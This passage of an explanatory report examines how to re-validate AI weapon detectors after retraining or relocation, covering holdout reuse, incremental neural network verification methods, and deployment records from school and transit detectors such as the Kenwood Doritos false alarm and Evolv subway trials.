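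*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed another way to reuse test data. It draws on differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about individual cases. According to Feng and colleagues, such methods need test sets far larger than many fields can supply. An owner with a few hundred staged weapon trials would probably have too few.

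Reusing test sets has done less damage in practice than the worst cases suggest. Researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image collections, and accuracy dropped by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of those drops to distribution shift between the old and new test sets. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports that improvements on the old test sets largely carried over to the new ones.

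However, those collections have 10,000 or more test images, and chance affects a choice much more when it is based on 60 or 200 staged trials. Detailed feedback adds to the risk. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the size of the test set needed for safe reuse can grow steeply with the number of criteria a tester reports on. Separate scores for each weapon, distance and light level help the developer improve the detector, but they also make the test set easier to overfit.

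The simplest protection is to divide the staged scenes before retraining begins, with different actors, weapons and days in each part. The owner uses one part to choose the version and its threshold, and tests on the other only once, after making both choices. If the result is disappointing and leads to more retraining, *Model validation in machine learning* requires a new, unused test set, which for a weapon detector means staging and filming new trials.

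## Mathematical proofs about a detector and what survives a change

Unlike a set of staged trials, a mathematical proof about a neural network shows that the output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Write f for the network, D for the set of inputs and A for the set of acceptable outputs. The proof then establishes that

f(x) ∈ A for every x ∈ D

For a weapon detector, D might contain one image of a gun at every brightness from 10% darker to 10% brighter, and A might contain every score above the alarm threshold. Moving the detector changes D and retraining it changes f, so an owner with a proof for the entrance needs to know how much of it still holds in the square.

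### How a prover finds bounds

A neural network alternates weighted sums with simple nonlinear steps. The most common step, ReLU, replaces a negative number with 0 and leaves a positive one unchanged. A proving program, or prover, starts with the range of each input and works out the range of every value in the first layer. It then uses those ranges to bound the values in the second layer, and so on to the output.

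Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with part of a small network. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and

n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)

n₂ = ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂)

n₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

n₄ = ReLU(2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃)

n₁ and n₂ each have a maximum of 3, and n₃ has a minimum of 0. From these, the prover calculates that n₄ is at most 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 − 0 = 12. This bound is true but loose, because n₁ reaches 3 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, while n₂ reaches 3 only when x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1. The real maximum of n₄ is 6.

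Suppose the requirement is that n₄ never exceeds 10. A bound of 12 is too loose to prove this, so the prover splits the problem into two cases. If x₁ is less than 2x₂, then n₁ is 0 and n₄ is at most 6. Otherwise x₂ is at most half of x₁, which limits n₂ to 1.5 and n₄ to 9. Both cases meet the requirement, so the proof is complete.

If a case remains undecided, the prover splits it again at another ReLU. This method, called branch and bound, builds a tree of cases. The search ends with a proof, with a counterexample (an input that breaks the requirement), or when time runs out. Only neurons whose input could have either sign need a split, but 20 of them can produce about a million cases. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast on all of them.

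### How a margin absorbs a change

A detector with one input shows what can happen to a finished proof. Let x be the brightness of part of an image, from 0 to 1, and let s be the amount by which the detector's score exceeds its alarm threshold:

s = 2x − 0.5

The detector must raise an alarm, which requires s > 0. For x from 0.4 to 0.6, the lowest value of s is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the requirement holds with a margin of 0.3.

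Suppose the owner moves the unchanged detector to a darker place, where x can fall to 0.2. At x = 0.2, s is −0.1 and the detector stays silent. The old proof is still correct for brightness from 0.4 to 0.6, but the requirement fails on the wider range.

Suppose instead that the brightness range stays the same and retraining changes the weight from 2 to 2.1 and the constant from −0.5 to −0.6. A change of 0.1 in each can move the score by at most 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.16. This is less than the margin of 0.3, so the requirement still holds and the old proof can still be used. The bound of 0.16 assumes that both changes move the score in the same direction. Here they partly cancel, and the score at x = 0.4 drops by only 0.06.

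An owner who moves a detector often retrains it too, and both changes use up the same margin. If the range now starts at 0.3, the old detector's margin shrinks to 0.1, which is too small to cover a possible change of 0.16. The retrained detector still meets the requirement, since its s is 0.03 at x = 0.3, but the owner needs a new calculation to show it.

### The same network with more inputs

Real networks have too many layers for such a simple calculation, but a finished proof provides useful bounds for each layer. Cheng and Yan give three conditions under which those bounds also cover a larger input set. Each is sufficient but not necessary, so a proof that fails all three might still extend to the new inputs.

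The simplest condition is that the first two layers map every input in the larger set to values inside the old second-layer bounds. If this holds, the rest of the old proof applies unchanged. In the small network above, raising the upper limit of both inputs from 1 to 1.1 gives a rough bound of 12.4 for n₄, which is outside the old bound of 12. But an exact calculation gives a maximum of 6.2, so the old proof does cover the new inputs. If the second-layer values do fall outside the old bounds, the prover can check whether the values at a later layer fall back inside the old bounds for that layer.

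The remaining condition uses a Lipschitz constant, a number ℓ such that the output never changes by more than ℓ times the change in the input. If every new input is within a distance κ of an old one, its output differs from the old one's by at most ℓκ. In the brightness example, ℓ is 2, so extending the range from 0.4 down to 0.3 can lower the score by at most 0.2, which is less than the margin.

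Networks can be far more sensitive than that. In an example from Cheng and Yan, ℓ = 100 and the output is allowed to range from −10 to 10. An earlier proof shows that it stays between 1 and 8 on the old inputs. New inputs within 0.02 of the old ones could change the output by up to 2, widening its range to −1 to 10, which is still acceptable. At a distance of 0.2, the output could change by up to 20, and the condition would fail.

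They tested their approach on a one-tenth-scale model car that steered by camera. Extending the proof to newly encountered inputs took 0.16% to 5.27% as long as the original proof. However, they verified only the layers after the convolutional layers, which turn an image into features. They used the range of feature values recorded on the track, plus a buffer, as the input set. The proof therefore covers what the car does with those features, but does not establish which images produce them.

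An old proof can also cover new inputs that look quite different from the original ones. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022) first proved that a small classifier of handwritten digits kept its answer when every pixel changed by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then let the pixels in a 2 × 2 square take any value, as if a speck of dirt hid them. These images are outside the original set, but their bounds were inside those of the old proof in 61% of cases after the first layer and 83% after the fifth.

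Part of the reason is that bounds become looser at each layer, so one set of bounds is more likely to contain another. Fischer and colleagues suggest that networks also give similar images increasingly similar internal values. The classifier had only five layers of 100 neurons, and a change of setting affects far more than four pixels.

### Learned conflicts

Elsaleh and colleagues save time by reusing results from earlier proofs about the same network. When their prover finds that a combination of active and inactive neurons cannot lead to a violation, it stores the combination as a "conflict" and skips it in later proofs. This is sound only if the new input set and the new set of forbidden outputs each lie within the old ones.

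The small network shows why. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, n₁ and n₂ cannot both be active, because that would require x₁ > 2x₂ and x₂ > 2x₁ at once. The same is true for any range within this one, such as 0 to 0.5. But if the range grows to include negative values, both neurons can be active, for example when x₁ = x₂ = −1. A prover that still skipped this combination could miss a violation.

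An owner therefore can't reuse conflicts from the entrance on a larger set of inputs that includes the square. The owner could safely start with the larger set and, if the prover runs out of time, divide it into parts and reuse the conflicts in each. Elsaleh and colleagues tried this on 491 problems from the design of a spacecraft docking system, and the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. In a search for the largest safe change to images of digits, reusing conflicts cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds.

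### A changed network with the same requirement

Retraining changes the weights, so stored conflicts and layer bounds may no longer be correct. Cheng and Yan therefore check the old bounds against the new weights one layer at a time. Suppose the old proof showed that the first layer's values stay inside a set S₁, that the second layer turns everything in S₁ into something in S₂, and so on to an acceptable output. If each new layer still does this, the requirement holds for the new network. The checks are independent, so several computers can share them.

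The prover can also keep only some of the old bounds. For a six-layer network, it might keep the bounds for layers 2 and 4 and check two layers at a time, which is slower but more likely to succeed. Alternatively, if the old proof used a simplified network whose possible outputs include all those of the original, the owner only has to show that the simplified network's outputs also include all those of the retrained network.

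If a single layer fails its check, the prover computes wider bounds for that layer and carries them through the later layers until they fit inside the old bounds again. In the worst case they never do, and the prover has to start from scratch.

On fine-tuned versions of the model car's network, the slowest check took between 4.19% and 37.52% of the original time. Running the checks one after another would take longer. Cheng and Yan kept the convolutional layers fixed during fine-tuning so that all versions had the same input set. Retraining every layer on footage from a square would change the features, and the recorded ranges would no longer describe them.

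*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) instead reuses the tree of cases. In its worked example, the original proof takes nine bounding calculations. Four are too loose and lead to splits, and the other five settle the final cases. After a small change to the weights, the paper's tool, IVAN, goes straight to the five final cases. It can also remove splits that barely tightened the bounds, which in this example leaves three calculations.

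IVAN uses the old tree only as a guide to where to split. It recalculates the bounds for every final case with the new weights and splits further where necessary, so its answer is correct however much the weights have changed. IVAN saves less time when the change is large. The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than a proof from scratch after the researchers rounded each network's weights to 16 or 8 bits.

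| Network | Neurons | Speed-up, 16-bit | Speed-up, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Small photographs, standard | 4,852 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Small photographs, wide | 6,244 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Small photographs, deep | 6,756 | 3.2 | 1.3 |

Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights more, and it gave a smaller speed-up for every network. The largest saving on a single problem cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, while easy problems became slightly slower. The table includes no networks retrained for a new setting, and retraining could change the weights more than rounding does. IVAN also needs both networks to have the same architecture, so it does not help an owner who switches to a different detector design.

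Ugare and colleagues prove how far the weights of the last layer can change before the old tree might stop being sufficient:

largest safe change = m / (c × η)

Here m is the old margin, c is the size of the coefficients in the requirement, and η is the largest possible size of the values entering the last layer. In the brightness example, m is 0.3, c is 1 and η is 0.6, so the weight can move by up to 0.5 if the constant stays the same. At a weight of 1.5, the lowest score is still 0.1.

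### A real wildfire detector

veriFIRE, a project of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the defence company Elbit Systems, applies such proofs to an airborne wildfire detector. One network picks out suspicious spots in infrared images. A second network scores each spot from two crops of 25 × 25 pixels, one from an earlier frame without a fire and one from the current frame.

Amir, Freund and colleagues (2022) described the project in *veriFIRE* before it had produced any proofs. Ideally they would have proved that the second network recognises every possible wildfire, but they found this "difficult to formulate rigorously". Most provers focus on showing that slight changes to the pixels leave the answer unchanged, which was of limited interest to potential clients. But clients might want a guarantee that if the system detects a small fire, it will also detect a stronger one in the same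 scene. The researchers therefore set out to prove that strengthening a fire never lowers its score.

Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, report the results. They took 2,011 recorded backgrounds and added a simulated fire to each. For a background b, a fire t and the second network f, they asked whether

f(b + αt) ≥ f(b + t) for every α from 1 to 2

Making the fire up to twice as intense must never lower its score below its starting value. The only unknown is α, so the prover searches over one number instead of 1,250 pixel values.

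They also tested whether the alarm still goes off despite differences between sensors. An early, distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the optics spread its light over neighbouring pixels. The amount of blur varies even between sensors of the same model. The score had to stay above the alarm threshold for every blur, position within a pixel and fire intensity in a set range.

| Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Ran out of time |
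|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger fire never scores below the original | 1,134 (56%) | 877 (44%) | 0 |
| The alarm survives every allowed blur, position and intensity | 548 (27%) | 212 (11%) | 1,251 (62%) |

(The paper's description of the blur test mentions 1,698 backgrounds, but its results add up to 2,011.)

A counterexample to the property about stronger fires can still trigger the alarm, because the score can drop below its starting value and remain above the alarm threshold. The property is weaker than the one Amir and colleagues defined, which compared every pair of intensities. A score that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and then falls to 0.7 as the fire grows would satisfy the 2026 version but not the original one.

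A counterexample in the blur test is more serious, because it is a simulated fire within the required range that fails to trigger the alarm. The prover found these in 44 seconds on average, while successful proofs took more than two hours. It had a four-hour limit and had to search over four unknown numbers, compared with one in the intensity test. The blur test is also more like a change of setting than the intensity test is, since replacing a camera can alter blur in the same way.

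The proofs apply only to the second network, so the first one could still miss a fire. They use simulated fires, and each proof is for a single background, so a flight over different terrain will produce images that none of the proofs cover. The blur test also relies on a small network that imitates the manufacturer's blur formula. Its errors in testing were below the sensor's noise, but Refaeli and colleagues have not yet verified this network.

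The developers use the counterexamples to choose new training data. Training on that data improves the detector but changes its weights, so the earlier proofs no longer cover it. Repeating all 2,011 intensity checks from scratch would take about 126 processor-hours at the reported average speed.

### How large a network a prover can handle

The second network in veriFIRE has 92,481 parameters, and Refaeli and colleagues say that real industrial models are often larger. An annual competition for provers, VNN-COMP, shows what sizes researchers attempt. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The problems for it ranged from changing one pixel to changing all of them. The provers did not necessarily solve the hard problems.

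Other networks were much smaller. Two classifiers of small photographs had 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The two vision transformers, the same family of networks as Co-DETR, had at most 76,000 parameters and classified only about 60% of small photographs correctly. Their designers had cut the number of layers to make proofs feasible.

The number of parameters is only part of what makes a network hard to verify. One network in the competition had up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, whereas an object detector has many inputs and outputs. The competition's detector is a version of YOLOv2 with most of its feature extractor replaced by a much smaller one, and it takes images of 52 × 52 pixels. Shrinking a 320-pixel-wide frame of real-crime footage from CCTV-Gun to that width would leave an average handgun less than three pixels across.

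The requirement for this detector is also modest. After any small change to the pixels, at least one box must still mark the same object with a score above a threshold. The requirement allows false boxes elsewhere in the image. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses the same small design. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making detectors more robust, likewise concludes that formal verification is "not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets".

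Provers can also be wrong. In the main part of the 2025 competition, three of the seven tools gave answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, although one of the three uses sampling and is not claimed to be rigorous. Kaulen and colleagues also found inputs that broke a requirement on one computer but met it on another because of tiny rounding differences. When a margin is very small, changing the hardware could therefore affect whether a requirement holds.

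### Why "works in an open area" is hard to prove

The main problem is that "works in an open area" has no exact mathematical form, and faster provers would not solve that. A change in brightness can be defined exactly as adding the same number, between −0.1 and 0.1, to every pixel. Stating the wider claim would require defining the set of all images a camera in the area could record, with every crowd, shadow and gun, and a rule for which of them show a weapon. That rule would itself be a perfect weapon detector. Proofs therefore cover narrow properties that people can write down.

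Some of these properties are very narrow. One benchmark in the 2025 competition concerns an indoor camera that moves slightly while a network identifies objects. The movements include a shift of 0.01 millimetres and a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Moving a camera from an entrance to a square is a far larger change.

A proof can cover more kinds of change if a second network generates them. In another of the benchmarks, a generator slants images of handwritten digits, and the prover checks the classifier on every slant the generator can produce within a set range. A similar generator might add rain or dusk to footage of armed people. The proof would then cover only the generated conditions, and the owner would still need tests to show that real rain or dusk looks like them.

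Advocates of proofs answer that narrow guarantees can still support a wider case. Refaeli and colleagues see proofs as a complement to tests of average behaviour, because a proof covers a range of conditions and a counterexample identifies a specific weakness. For example, an owner could film staged weapons in the square and prove, for each recorded frame, that the detector would still raise the alarm if the brightness changed by any amount up to 10%. The trials would supply evidence about people, weapons and distances, and the proofs would extend it to light levels that nobody filmed.

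This is a reasonable answer when the property addresses a known cause of failure. The distortion tests by Corral-Sanz and colleagues showed that darkness is one such cause. But a proof about brightness provides no evidence about whether the detector will recognize a gun half hidden by a hand or mistake an umbrella for a rifle. Current tools may not be able to prove even the brightness property for the full-size detectors that owners install.

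## Records of threat detectors in schools, transit and other public places

Proofs and staged trials cover conditions chosen in advance. An installed detector also has to handle whatever people carry past it, so its record of alarms and searches can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. American schools have produced several such records since 2024, including one for a sensor that had good laboratory results but never went into regular use.

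### A Wi-Fi sensor at Hempfield Area High School

Wi-AI is a system for finding concealed guns without a camera. Its maker, CurvePoint, grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Small sensors near a school entrance send out Wi-Fi signals and measure how people and the things they carry reflect and distort the signals. A model then looks for patterns it was trained to associate with a gun.

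In December 2025, Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania had CurvePoint's weapon-detection sensors at five doorways. Reese (2025), in *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector*, reports that CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, cited 95% accuracy and a 4% false-positive rate in the laboratory. Smith acknowledged that a real school might contain weapons, or ways of hiding them, that the model had not been trained on. Hempfield was to be one of 15 pilot districts. Installation was free, and the agreement set a fee of $60,000 a year for the first three years.

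The system was to spend 30 to 60 days collecting data and training as students and staff came in, according to CBS News' *How AI technology could help Pittsburgh-area schools enhance security*. According to StateScoop's *New gun-detection system uses Wi-Fi to sense concealed weapons*, Smith offered to agree on acceptance criteria with the first schools, which would bring the system online only if it met them. No outsider had audited the 95% figure. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the company to pay for an independent evaluation and publish the data, and Smith said CurvePoint would be glad to discuss a review in April 2026.

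By November 2026, the school had switched the system off without launching it full-time. It had mistaken binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The superintendent, Mark Holtzman, told a local television station that the system was "not near 95%". Smith replied that Hempfield had been a testing and evaluation site "rather than an operational deployment", and blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency". The district will get its money back and is open to another trial.

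The two accounts are compatible. If Hempfield was a test site, the test worked, because it kept an unreliable detector from becoming the school's main protection. But neither Holtzman nor Smith gave a measured error rate for the school, so it is unknown how much worse the detector performed there than in the laboratory.

The model may also have learned less from months of training at the doors than the time suggests. Students walking in provide thousands of examples of harmless bags but probably none of guns. Unless staff also carried test weapons through the same doorways, the model had no way to learn how a gun distorts the signal there. Walls, doors and lockers also reflect Wi-Fi, so a gun might produce a different pattern in a school entrance than in a laboratory.

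### Sixty alarms a day

Even if the system had performed as well as it did in the laboratory, it would have been hard to use. If 1,500 people enter a school each day and the sensor checks each of them once, a 4% false-alarm rate means staff would have to deal with 60 false alarms a day, or 10,800 over a 180-day school year. If one person brought in a gun once that year, staff would have to pick out any alarm it triggered from all the false ones.

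The false alarms would also come close together. Daniel Castagna, superintendent of the nearby Chartiers Valley district, told Reese that 1,000 high school students may have to get through one or two entrances in 20 to 25 minutes. A 4% false-alarm rate would produce 40 false alarms in that time, or one every 30 to 38 seconds. If each search took two minutes, three or four people would have to search continuously. Castagna was explaining the drawbacks of metal detectors, but the arithmetic applies to any detector with that rate.

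To cause only one false alarm a day among 1,500 people, the false alarm rate would have to be 60 times lower, at about 0.07%. If a school recorded about 4,500 harmless entries in a row without an alarm, which would take three school days, it could be 95% confident that the rate was that low, provided the entries were independent. Many students bring the same bag and bottle every day, so the entries would not be fully independent, and a careful tester would spread the test over more days and seasons.

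The 95% figure is harder to interpret because Smith did not define "accuracy". If it means the share of all cases that the system judged correctly, and half of the people in the laboratory test carried a gun, then a 4% false-alarm rate implies a 94% detection rate. At a school where almost nobody is armed, a system with that false-alarm rate would be about 96% accurate even if it missed every gun. By this definition, an accuracy well below 95% at Hempfield would mean well over 75 false alarms a day among 1,500 entries, but Holtzman may have been using the word more loosely.

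### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

On the evening of October 20, 2025, four students sat outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, eating Doritos and waiting for a ride home after football practice. The school system uses Omnilert, software that searches footage from existing security cameras for guns. Omnilert flagged one of the students, 16-year-old Taki Allen. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the students and found no weapon.

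Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
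| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The detector's error was over by 7:06, but its cause is less clear. Maryland's inspector general for education found that the software had reacted not just to the bag but to "the student's hand movement, including its position and angle", with an unidentified item extending slightly beyond the fingers, as quoted in The Baltimore Banner, a local newspaper. An Omnilert spokesperson instead blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image.

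How to prevent a repeat depends on the cause. If the model has learned to associate a hand near the hip with a gun, it needs more training pictures of people holding harmless things in that position. If the cause was evening light on a shiny bag, it needs more pictures taken after dark, or the site needs better lighting. Someone could find out which it was by filming the same pose with the bag, with a phone and with an empty hand, by day and by night.

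The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyzes moving objects and does not use race or gender. Allen's grandfather still believes that bias played a part. A detector can make more mistakes about some groups than others even if race is not one of its inputs, for example if dark objects stand out less against dark skin in poor light. Finding out whether this one does would require comparing its false-alarm rates between groups.

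According to the students' later lawsuit, the software had 90% confidence that the object was a gun. The meaning of that figure depends on how common guns were in the data behind the score. Suppose the score was a genuine probability, learned from images of which half showed a gun, and 1 person in 100,000 at the school is armed. The correction for prevalence that Saerens and colleagues derived then lowers the probability that the object was a gun from 90% to about 1 in 11,000.

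Real emergencies are also rare, according to the district's own figures. The Banner reports that the system had produced thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The false-alarm rate per camera may still be low, since even 10,000 alerts from 7,000 cameras over a year and a half would be less than one alert per camera per year. Some of the other 99% may also have been correct, because a correct alert for a police officer's holstered gun would not require a call.

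### Why a cancelled alert still brought the police

Trained reviewers recognised the mistake within two minutes, so the safeguard against false alarms initially worked, but the correction was not communicated effectively to everyone else. According to the Banner, 15 people received the Kenwood notification, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general noted that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police who had already cleared the school grounds.

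District rules say that principals receive alerts only for awareness, and that safety staff at the central office decide whether to call the police. There was little training on those rules. Investigators were told that administrators had received in-person instruction before the system went live, but could not confirm it because nobody supplied attendance logs. They recommended training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* adds the finding that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

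The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators. A better detector might have prevented this incident, but a cancellation that nobody could miss would also limit the harm from every future false alarm. A neighbouring district that uses the same software offers some support for this. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, one of its security officials says it has had no false alarm as serious as Kenwood's because it sends alerts to trained security staff, not principals. This is one official's account, and it concerns the consequences of false alarms, not their number.

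The four students sued on November 17, 2026. They say at least six police cars arrived and the officers had not seen the cancellation, according to Simpson (2026), *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. In the complaint, they also allege an earlier human error that is missing from the district's timeline. They say Omnilert's own reviewers looked at the image, failed to spot the mistake and passed it on, according to a report in *The Guardian* relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). No court has yet tested these claims.

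The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, summarizes their lawsuit in *Omnilert*. The suit alleges an unlawful stop and search by the police, inadequate procedures at the schools, and negligence by the company. The students want damages and a court order that bars the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, but the order would not require a lower false-alarm rate.

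Omnilert's liability may depend on whether the later human mistakes break the causal link between its alert and the harm. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, argues that those mistakes "don't necessarily erase" the company's own negligence (quoted in Eberhart, 2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*).

### A missed gun and six found ones in Nashville

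Nine months before the Kenwood alert, the same company's software missed a real gun. In January 2025, a 17-year-old took a handgun into Antioch High School in Nashville, killed a 16-year-old girl, injured another student and then died by suicide. StateScoop reports that investigators traced the miss to the cameras' location. SecurityInfoWatch reports that they blamed the cameras' position relative to the attacker, not the underlying model.

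Retraining the model can't help if no camera gets a usable view of the gun, so an owner also has to test camera positions after a move. In an open square, where people approach from every side and coats hide most weapons, the main limit on detection may be the share of weapons that a camera can see. A benchmark in which every image shows a gun would not reveal this limit.

Nashville's schools then installed what SecurityInfoWatch calls a similar system across the district, and by March 2026 it had found at least six guns. SecurityInfoWatch presents this as evidence that the technology can work with good positioning and coverage. But some of the guns may not have been visible to a camera. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) describes an arrest in Nashville on March 6, after a detector identified a loaded handgun in a student's backpack. A camera can't see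 into a backpack, so another kind of sensor presumably found this gun. If so, the find shows the value of adding a second type of detector, not of moving the cameras.

Keeping six guns out of classrooms is a success, but the system's detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many guns got through. The rate would be 100% if none did and 50% if six did.

A miss is usually recorded only if someone later sees or fires the gun. Castagna told StateScoop that CurvePoint, in its sales pitch, had cited research in which 90% of mass shooters admitted bringing the weapon to the site several times before the attack. Castagna did not name the research. If the figure is even roughly right, most armed entries go unrecorded, and a detector could go years without a recorded miss while missing nearly every weapon.

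Some threats get through for reasons other than a detector's miss. Blad describes a Dallas high school where a student walked through metal detectors in April 2024 and later shot a classmate. School police blamed human error. A year later, another student got in through a locked side door that a classmate had opened, and wounded four people. A log of the detectors' alarms would not include the second gun, because it came in through the side door.

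### Evolv's scanners in the subway and in schools

Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use electromagnetic sensors and a trained model to find weapons without making people empty their pockets. New York City tried them at 20 subway stations in the summer of 2024. The police department reported 2,749 scans over 30 days, with 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns.

False alarms occurred in 4.3% of scans, close to the laboratory figure for the Wi-Fi sensor. At that rate, scanning a million passengers would produce about 43,000 false alarms. About one alarm in 11 was for a knife. The trial covered only about 90 scans a day, so it did not test how staff would manage a rush-hour crowd.

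Finding no guns in 2,749 scans is almost no evidence of whether the scanners can detect them. If passengers carried guns as often as travellers at US airport checkpoints, that many scans would include an average of 0.02 guns, so even a perfect scanner would probably have found none. Staged trials with test weapons carried among the passengers would have measured how often the scanners detect weapons.

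The US Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, challenged Evolv's claims about schools, alleging that the company had misrepresented how well certain products worked. The two sides settled in November 2024. Blad reports that Evolv admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to change its marketing. It also offered 65 school districts the chance to end their contracts early, and five asked to do so. The other 60 may have stayed because they were satisfied or because they had no replacement, so the low number does not show that their scanners were accurate.

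Schools can reduce false alarms by lowering a scanner's sensitivity, but Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant in Ohio, warned in Blad's article that they then risk missing guns and knives. Staff see every false alarm, and students have to wait while it is checked, but nobody notices when the scanner misses a weapon. A district that adjusts its scanners in response to complaints will therefore tend to set the sensitivity too low.

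### Changing what people carry

Some schools have changed what students do at the detector instead of adjusting the detector itself. When the Hempfield School District tried OpenGate walk-through detectors in February 2024, it asked students to take laptops out of their bags and to bring plastic water bottles, because metal ones could set off the machine, according to WHJB's *Hempfield School District to Test New Weapons Detection System at High School* (2024). Blad reports that schools in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, tell students to hold laptops above their heads as they pass through, so staff can see what triggered the alarm.

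Teaching students what to carry is an inexpensive way to lower the false-alarm rate, and because the model stays the same, it loses none of its ability to detect threats. But this depends on the same people coming back every day and following instructions. Visitors to a public square have not received instructions about items such as water bottles. A detector with a good record at such a school may therefore raise far more alarms in the square, even if it performs identically on each object.

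### A hospital alert whose misses someone counted

Detectors moved to a new setting are better measured in hospitals, because cases that an alert missed show up in patients' later records. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, sold a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

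Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 843 of which involved sepsis. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of the stays it flagged did not involve sepsis. Epic had reported that the model would score a patient with sepsis higher than one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan it did so 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

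The study did not settle what caused the gap. In 2022, according to the news site STAT, Epic revised the model, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The new definition suggests that part of the gap came from concept shift, since the company and the outside evaluators had defined the start of sepsis somewhat differently. The advice on local training implies that differences between hospitals mattered too.

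A later study at the same university raised a third possibility, that the original model had been weaker than it looked. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the model did about as well as chance when they excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis. It had apparently been picking up signs of the clinicians' suspicions, such as the tests they ordered. Testers could overrate a weapon detector in the same way if they counted alarms that it raised only after people had started to run.

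### Telling a new setting from a weak detector

Nobody can yet tell which of two explanations is right for Hempfield. The detector may have failed to generalise, so that the 95% figure was right for the laboratory but wrong for the school. Or the laboratory test may have included so few bottles and binders that even a weak detector could pass it. An outside tester could find out by carrying the same bags and test guns through a sensor in both places. If the sensor did equally badly in both, the move was not the cause.

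Such comparisons are rare partly because vendors and school districts hold the alarm logs privately. Blad notes that no federal agency tracks the use of AI weapon detectors. MCSS (2025), Maryland's school safety agency, is spending two years studying weapon detection in the state's public middle and high schools, but its published reports will leave out information about individual schools and school systems, which state law protects. The incidents that become public are a skewed sample, because companies and officials announce the guns they find, and lawsuits and investigations reveal the worst false alarms, while routine needless searches go unreported.

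WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026) reports that the district has used OpenGate in its secondary schools for two years and now also uses it at home football games. With the equipment it already has, the district could compare the same kind of detector at a school entrance and at a crowded sports event. If staff at both counted the people who passed, the alarms and what each search found, the district could compare the false-alarm rates. Carrying a test weapon through the gates 59 times in each place, under varied conditions, would show whether the detection rate in either place falls below 95%.

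## Rules for approving a detector that has been changed

Whether a retrained or relocated detector needs a new approval depends on who approved the original and what that approval covered. The official schemes for airport explosives scanners and hospital AI software both include rules for later changes. The European Union's AI Act also has such rules, though they probably do not apply to an ordinary gun-detection camera.

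### Airport scanners

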